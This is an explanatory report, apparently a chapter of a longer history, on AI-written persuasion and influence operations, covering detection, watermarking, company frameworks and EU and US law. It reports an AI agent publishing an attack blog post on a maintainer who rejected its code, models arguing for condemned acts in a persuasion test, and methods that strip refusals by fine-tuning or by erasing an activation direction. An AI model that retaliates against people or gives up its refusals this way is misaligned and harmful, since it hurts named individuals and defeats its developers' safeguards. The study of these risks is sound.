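BBC News reported in December 2023 that members of Congress had repeated one false story from DCWeekly, which claimed that associates of President Zelensky had bought two yachts with American aid money. The story spread through a planted video and a chain of accounts and websites, so we can't credit its success to the model alone. The rewritten articles around it may have helped by making the site look like a working newspaper.

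### How much of the web do models write?

Covert operations produce only a small part of the machine-written text that people encounter. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Zhen Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a detector to compare posts on three platforms from January 2022, before ChatGPT's release, with posts from October 2024.

| Platform | January 2022 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
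| Medium | 1.77% | 37.03% |
| Quora | 2.06% | 38.95% |
| Reddit | 1.31% | 2.45% |

Few people were posting machine-written text in January 2022, so the first column is a rough estimate of the detector's false alarms. If the detector flags 1.31% of human posts on Reddit and 90% of machine-written ones (an assumed figure), the true share t in October 2024 satisfies

0.0245 = 0.90t + 0.0131(1 − t)

This gives t = 1.3%, about half the reported figure. The same correction for Medium gives 40%, slightly more than reported. False alarms therefore greatly inflate the Reddit figure but can't explain the rise on the other two platforms.

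The difference between platforms probably reflects what people write there. Medium hosts long articles and Quora hosts answers to questions, and a chatbot can produce either on request. Reddit consists largely of short exchanges in communities that often dislike automated posts. Short replies are also harder to classify, so the detector may have missed more AI-written replies on Reddit.

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) cites research by Hanley and Durumeric, who found that between January 2022 and May 2023 the number of synthetic articles grew by 57.3% on mainstream news sites and by 474% on disinformation sites. These growth rates don't show what share of the articles was synthetic.

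Machine-written text isn't necessarily deceptive. These figures would include people who ask a chatbot to correct their English and companies that use one to advertise their products. All the figures are at least two years old, and text has become far cheaper to generate since then. The main consequence for influence operations may be that their comments are harder to spot, because fluent but generic writing no longer stands out.

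### Chatbots conditioned by their users and their makers

Public chatbots already have an audience because people come to them, so when a chatbot's conditioning goes wrong, many people can see the result at once.

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations, on Twitter in March 2016. Users soon taught it to write racist and antisemitic posts, partly by telling it to repeat what they said. Microsoft took it offline within a day, after more than 90,000 tweets, and said that a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness it had failed to foresee. Tay predates the language models in the rest of this history, but developers can still make the same mistake of letting strangers write part of the context that conditions a chatbot's replies, which some will use to steer it.

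In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher deliberately trained a model to produce abuse by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on more than three years of posts from a 4chan forum known for racism and extremism. Bots running the resulting model, GPT-4chan, posted about 15,000 messages on the same forum in a day without disclosing that they were bots. Some users noticed how fast the posts appeared and argued about who was behind them. Many researchers condemned the experiment because Kilcher had exposed people to a hateful bot without their consent and had put the model online for others to download. The experiment showed that one person could train such a model, but the forum was already full of similar posts, so the bots could change little there.

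Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on X. On 14 May 2025, it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that someone, whom it didn't name, had made an unauthorized change to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to review changes more strictly and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

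The second failure, in July, was worse. Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to an update that was active for about 16 hours and was separate from the language model. The update restored old instructions that told Grok to be unafraid of offending politically correct people, match the tone of the post it was answering and reply like a human. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to prioritize engaging replies over its other values and to reinforce what users had already written, including hateful views.

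This explanation fits how conditioning works. Both the system prompt and the thread belong to C, the added information in the formula for a steered reply, so an instruction to match a post's tone produces friendly replies to friendly posts and abusive replies to abusive ones. The prompt could therefore produce antisemitic replies without an explicit instruction to write them, and a tester who tried it only on polite threads would have missed the problem. xAI reported that it had found the responsible lines by experiment, but it didn't publish the results, so outsiders have to rely on its account. Users had also noticed a separate instruction in the published prompt, that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. xAI removed that instruction while the replies were still causing outrage.

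In these cases, people could see that they were dealing with a chatbot, and it answered whoever had addressed it. A case from February 2026 involved an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected the agent's code contribution because the project reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, as he described in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

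The rejected contribution and the blog post were public, so the attack certainly appeared, but it is less certain who decided to write it. An anonymous person later claimed to be the agent's operator and denied ordering the post. According to this person, the agent worked mostly alone, using a personality file with instructions to have strong opinions and not back down. Outsiders can't rule out that the operator ordered the attack and then blamed the agent. If the account is true, a few general lines about character were enough to turn a routine rejection into a public attack on a named person, which the operator may never have imagined when writing them.

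## Tests of safeguards and the rules that now apply

Banning an account stops an operator only after the misuse has begun. Developers can also train a model to refuse, platforms can look for machine-written text, and platforms or lawmakers can require labels. In tests, labelling a message as AI-written made little or no difference to how much the message changed people's opinions, but telling people a chatbot's purpose halved its effect. The EU's new transparency rules require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but don't require them to disclose its purpose.

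### Whether models refuse to persuade

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help planning a murder. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested whether a model would try to persuade someone else to commit such an act. In their Attempt to Persuade Eval, a system prompt tells a model to convince the user of a statement. A second model plays a user who disagrees, and a third judges whether each reply attempts to persuade. The 600 statements range from harmless facts to conspiracy theories, and 100 of them concern acts that almost everyone condemns, including torture and human trafficking.

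Every model argued for the harmless facts and opinions. GPT-4o also argued for 59 of the 100 condemned acts, although it refused every request for help with them. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for about 30% of the acts, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused in almost every case. In one conversation, the simulated user rejected joining the terrorist group ISIS, saying that violence only leads to more suffering. Gemini asked in reply what would be justified if peaceful methods could never work.

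The set-up may partly explain the contrast in GPT-4o's behaviour. The instruction to persuade came from the operator, in the system prompt, while the request for help came from the user, and a model may follow operators more readily. The test also counts attempts to persuade rather than successes, because the model was not talking to real people.

These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, but newer ones still differ in how readily they comply. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 mostly resisted promoting the theories, while competing models mostly complied.

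Training can also remove refusals. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, using a method that got past the company's checks on training data. The model's refusal rate fell from between 9% and 39%, depending on the type of act, to at most 2%. OpenAI can respond by improving its checks or banning the customer.

The developer of an open model can't do either. A small Llama model refused nearly all of the condemned acts in the test, but anyone who downloads it can train it to comply. Training may not even be necessary. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single direction in the activations. When they erased that direction, a step similar to subtracting a steering vector, the models mostly stopped refusing. Refusals therefore restrain people who use a company's service or lack the skill or patience to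 modify a model, but not a determined covert group.

### Labels and disclosed intentions

Labeling a reply as AI-generated leaves its text unchanged and relies on readers to discount it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it. But the labels had no significant effect on how much people's attitudes changed, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

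Some earlier studies did find that attributing a text to an AI counted against it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. The findings may differ because the studies measured persuasion differently. People can express their opinion of AI when they rate an argument, but not when researchers compare their views on the policy before and after they see it. This doesn't explain every case, since the survey also describes a study in which people were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know the source.

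In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a more informative disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each chatted with a bot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The bot was told to hide its goal and to use facts and evidence, the instruction that had done best in the comparison of 19 models. One group saw no disclosure, a second saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and a card quoting the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

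| Disclosure | Change in support (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The card reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). The label itself probably failed because people already knew that they had talked to an AI. At least 98% knew this in every group, including the one without a label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore caution that labels might still be useful in a social media feed, where readers may not know what produced a post. A reply on Mill Road from "Dave, retired bus driver" would be such a case.

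The card's effect may also depend on its revealing an order to hide the goal, which looks bad. The experiment can't separate people's reaction to that order from their reaction to the campaign's aim. A campaign that openly said "this bot wants your vote" might lose less influence. On the other hand, participants had to complete two rounds of conversation, whereas real voters could read the card and leave. The "Sponsored" labels and warning in the book-buying experiment had a smaller and less certain effect, so revealing a motive may not always work this well. Disclosure also requires the operator to tell the truth about its intent, which a covert operation won't do.

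### Detecting short replies

If operators don't label their replies, platforms and readers have to recognize them. Researchers often measure a detector by its AUC, which is the probability that it gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) reports these results for single social media posts:

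| Detector | Researchers' own posts | Posts from another collection |
|---|---|---|
| FastDetect, without special training | 0.681 | 0.543 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the researchers' posts | 0.969 | 0.714 |
| Gemma 3, trained on the researchers' posts | 0.964 | 0.722 |

Training helps a great deal, but mainly with posts like those in the training data. Forum moderators would rarely know which model an operator used or how the operator steered it, so the right-hand column is closer to their situation.

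A detector's AUC doesn't show how many human replies it would wrongly flag. Suppose a model wrote 50 of the 1,000 replies on a forum, the moderators set their detector to flag only 1% of the human replies, and the scores for both kinds of reply follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.969, the detector would flag about 31 of the 50 machine-written replies and 10 human ones. With an AUC of 0.722, it would flag about 3 machine-written replies and the same 10 human ones, so most of the flagged replies would be human.

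Detectors do better on long texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays from before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely mistook these for AI writing, but GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted less confident results and essays labelled "mixed".

Requiring two detectors to agree can also reduce false positives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022 and found that their errors were almost independent. Both detectors wrongly flagged the same 5,278 pages, or 0.3%. Two detectors with independent errors would produce that rate if each alone wrongly flagged about 5.5% of pages. But a web page gives detectors far more evidence than a two-sentence reply, so the result may not hold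 for replies that short.

People aren't a reliable substitute. Song and colleagues' assistants could barely tell a fine-tuned model's counterspeech from human replies. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examined a Reddit forum where people judge images and videos together. The community was right 72.3% of the time. It was too suspicious, judging 55 real items to be AI-generated and 24 AI-generated items to be real. If people judge replies in the same way, some human posters on Mill Road will have to prove that they aren't bots.

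### What a watermark can do

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a program adds to a text while the model writes it. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before each draw. The program slightly raises the logits of the green ones. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a text of n tokens without a watermark should contain about n/2 of them, and a text with G green tokens gets the score

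z = (G − n/2) / (√n / 2)

Only about 3 in 100,000 human texts would score above 4 by chance. If the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 70%, the detector recognizes about 96% of 200-token texts, which score 5.7 on average, but only about 8% of 50-token replies, which average 2.8.

The EU's voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content takes this limit into account. Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, but "very short text" below that length is exempt, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). In English, 200 tokens is roughly 150 words, more than twice the length of a typical reply in Cima and colleagues' moderation study, so most forum replies would be exempt.

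If developers use the exemption to leave the watermark out of short texts, a platform can't detect it by testing all of an account's posts together, which could otherwise work in principle. Twenty watermarked posts of 50 tokens each would have an average score of about 12.6, which is unmistakable.

Thorough rewriting also removes a watermark, and people who run an open model can switch it off. A surviving watermark identifies the model's developer but not the operator's purpose, so the moderator's calming reply and the troll's mockery would carry the same mark.

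### Company thresholds for persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and models acting on their own. At the highest level of persuasion risk, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. Under the framework, such a model would have been too dangerous to keep developing without stronger safeguards.

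OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the persuasion category that April. The company now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Persuasion fits the last criterion badly, since opinions usually change slowly and can change back. But slow damage can be serious, and an election result is hard to reverse. One critic told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher told the magazine that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with a risk that is vague and hard to test before release.

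OpenAI has since partly restored the category. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with EU and Californian rules, lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk, including influence operations and election interference. However, it sets out three levels of danger for cyberattacks and none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The case reports support this to some extent, because the harm depended on how an operation reached its readers. But such monitoring can't work for the open models that OpenAI has also released.

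Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current wording in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably lead to severe harm on a large scale. Google must then show that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model publicly. The April 2026 version raised the recommended protection against theft of the model's weights, but Google still calls the threshold exploratory.

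Deciding whether a model has reached that level is difficult. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues that Google uses as a basis for its tests. More than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India talked to models about subjects such as investments and food supplements. The models were least effective at manipulating people about health. Success in one area didn't predict success in another, so a test on investments can't show whether a model is safe in an election.

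### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The troll's mockery on Mill Road is nasty but hardly deceptive, and significant harm from the campaigner's selective figure would be hard to prove. The ban has applied since February 2025. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the July 2026 amendments, the amendments didn't roll back any rule already in force.

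The Act also contains transparency duties and stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those meant to influence how people vote. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the amendments postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the main date for the transparency duties.

| EU rule | Applies from | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Requires significant harm |
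| Tell people they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 | Not needed where it is obvious |
| Put a machine-readable mark in AI-generated text | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | The code exempts short text |
| Label published text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 | Not needed after human review under editorial responsibility |
| High-risk rules, including for systems meant to influence votes | 2 December 2027 | Not yet in force |

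About 190 companies and organizations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. She adds that these rules generally don't apply to platforms that only host AI-generated content, although the Digital Services Act gives the largest platforms separate duties.

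On a forum in the EU, a bot that replies to people on its own would probably have to identify itself as an AI. But if a campaigner asks a chatbot for a reply and pastes it into the thread, the chatbot has interacted only with the campaigner, who already knows it is an AI. The campaigner may also avoid the duty to label AI-generated text by checking the reply and taking editorial responsibility for it. Both exceptions make sense for people who use a model as a writing aid, but they also cover much of what operators did by hand in the published misuse cases.

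In the United States, rules on undisclosed bots come mainly from the states. California's law, in force since July 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. It applies only if the operator also intends to deceive people about the content of the message, and operators aren't liable if they clearly disclose that the account is a bot. A campaign could therefore break the law by using an undisclosed bot, but a troll who used one only to start a fight wouldn't.

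Later state laws focus on customers. Since 2025, Maine has required businesses to disclose that they are using a chatbot if a reasonable consumer might mistake it for a person. Utah requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI in consumer transactions when a customer clearly asks.

### The dispute over limits on persuasion

Critics of OpenAI's decision want companies to treat a highly persuasive model as dangerous in itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that many problems with persuasion need a response from society, but argues that this doesn't excuse the company from preparing for them. One reason to act before release is that a company can't undo thousands of private conversations afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr make the narrower proposal that regulation should address what a persuasive system is trying to do. They point to the EU's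 rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name their sponsors.

The opposing view is that giving people evidence is an ordinary and valuable part of public debate, whoever or whatever writes it. King's own definition partly supports this view, since it counts factual persuasion as beneficial when it helps people act in their own interest. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Guardians and Offenders*, reviewed 372 studies and found that models which can produce abuse can also detect it, moderate it and write counterspeech. Limits on how persuasive a model may be would affect all of these uses. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o was about as good at talking people out of a theory as into it, so a test of persuasive power alone would have given both uses nearly the same score.

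In the United States, free speech law also makes broad limits difficult. In 1995, the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets because the Constitution protects anonymous political speech. A state that required a label on every AI-assisted political reply would probably face a similar challenge, although courts might treat a fully automated account differently from a person using a writing aid.

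The two sides disagree less about deception. Rules against invented identities, hidden sponsors and false claims would still let a campaign argue its case, and results from the accuracy instruction in the conspiracy experiments suggest that such rules needn't make honest arguments much less persuasive. But the rules wouldn't stop a campaign from misleading people with selected true facts, and someone would have to decide which claims are false. Many people wouldn't want to give a government or an AI company that power.

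Existing restrictions affect honest operators more than dishonest ones. A local candidate who follows OpenAI's terms may have to do without its tools, while a covert group can avoid those terms by downloading an open model. Disclosing intent can also put honest operators at a disadvantage. Participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment who saw the bot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. If a forum's moderator attached a card saying "this reply was written to calm you down", the angry poster on Mill Road might well become angrier.
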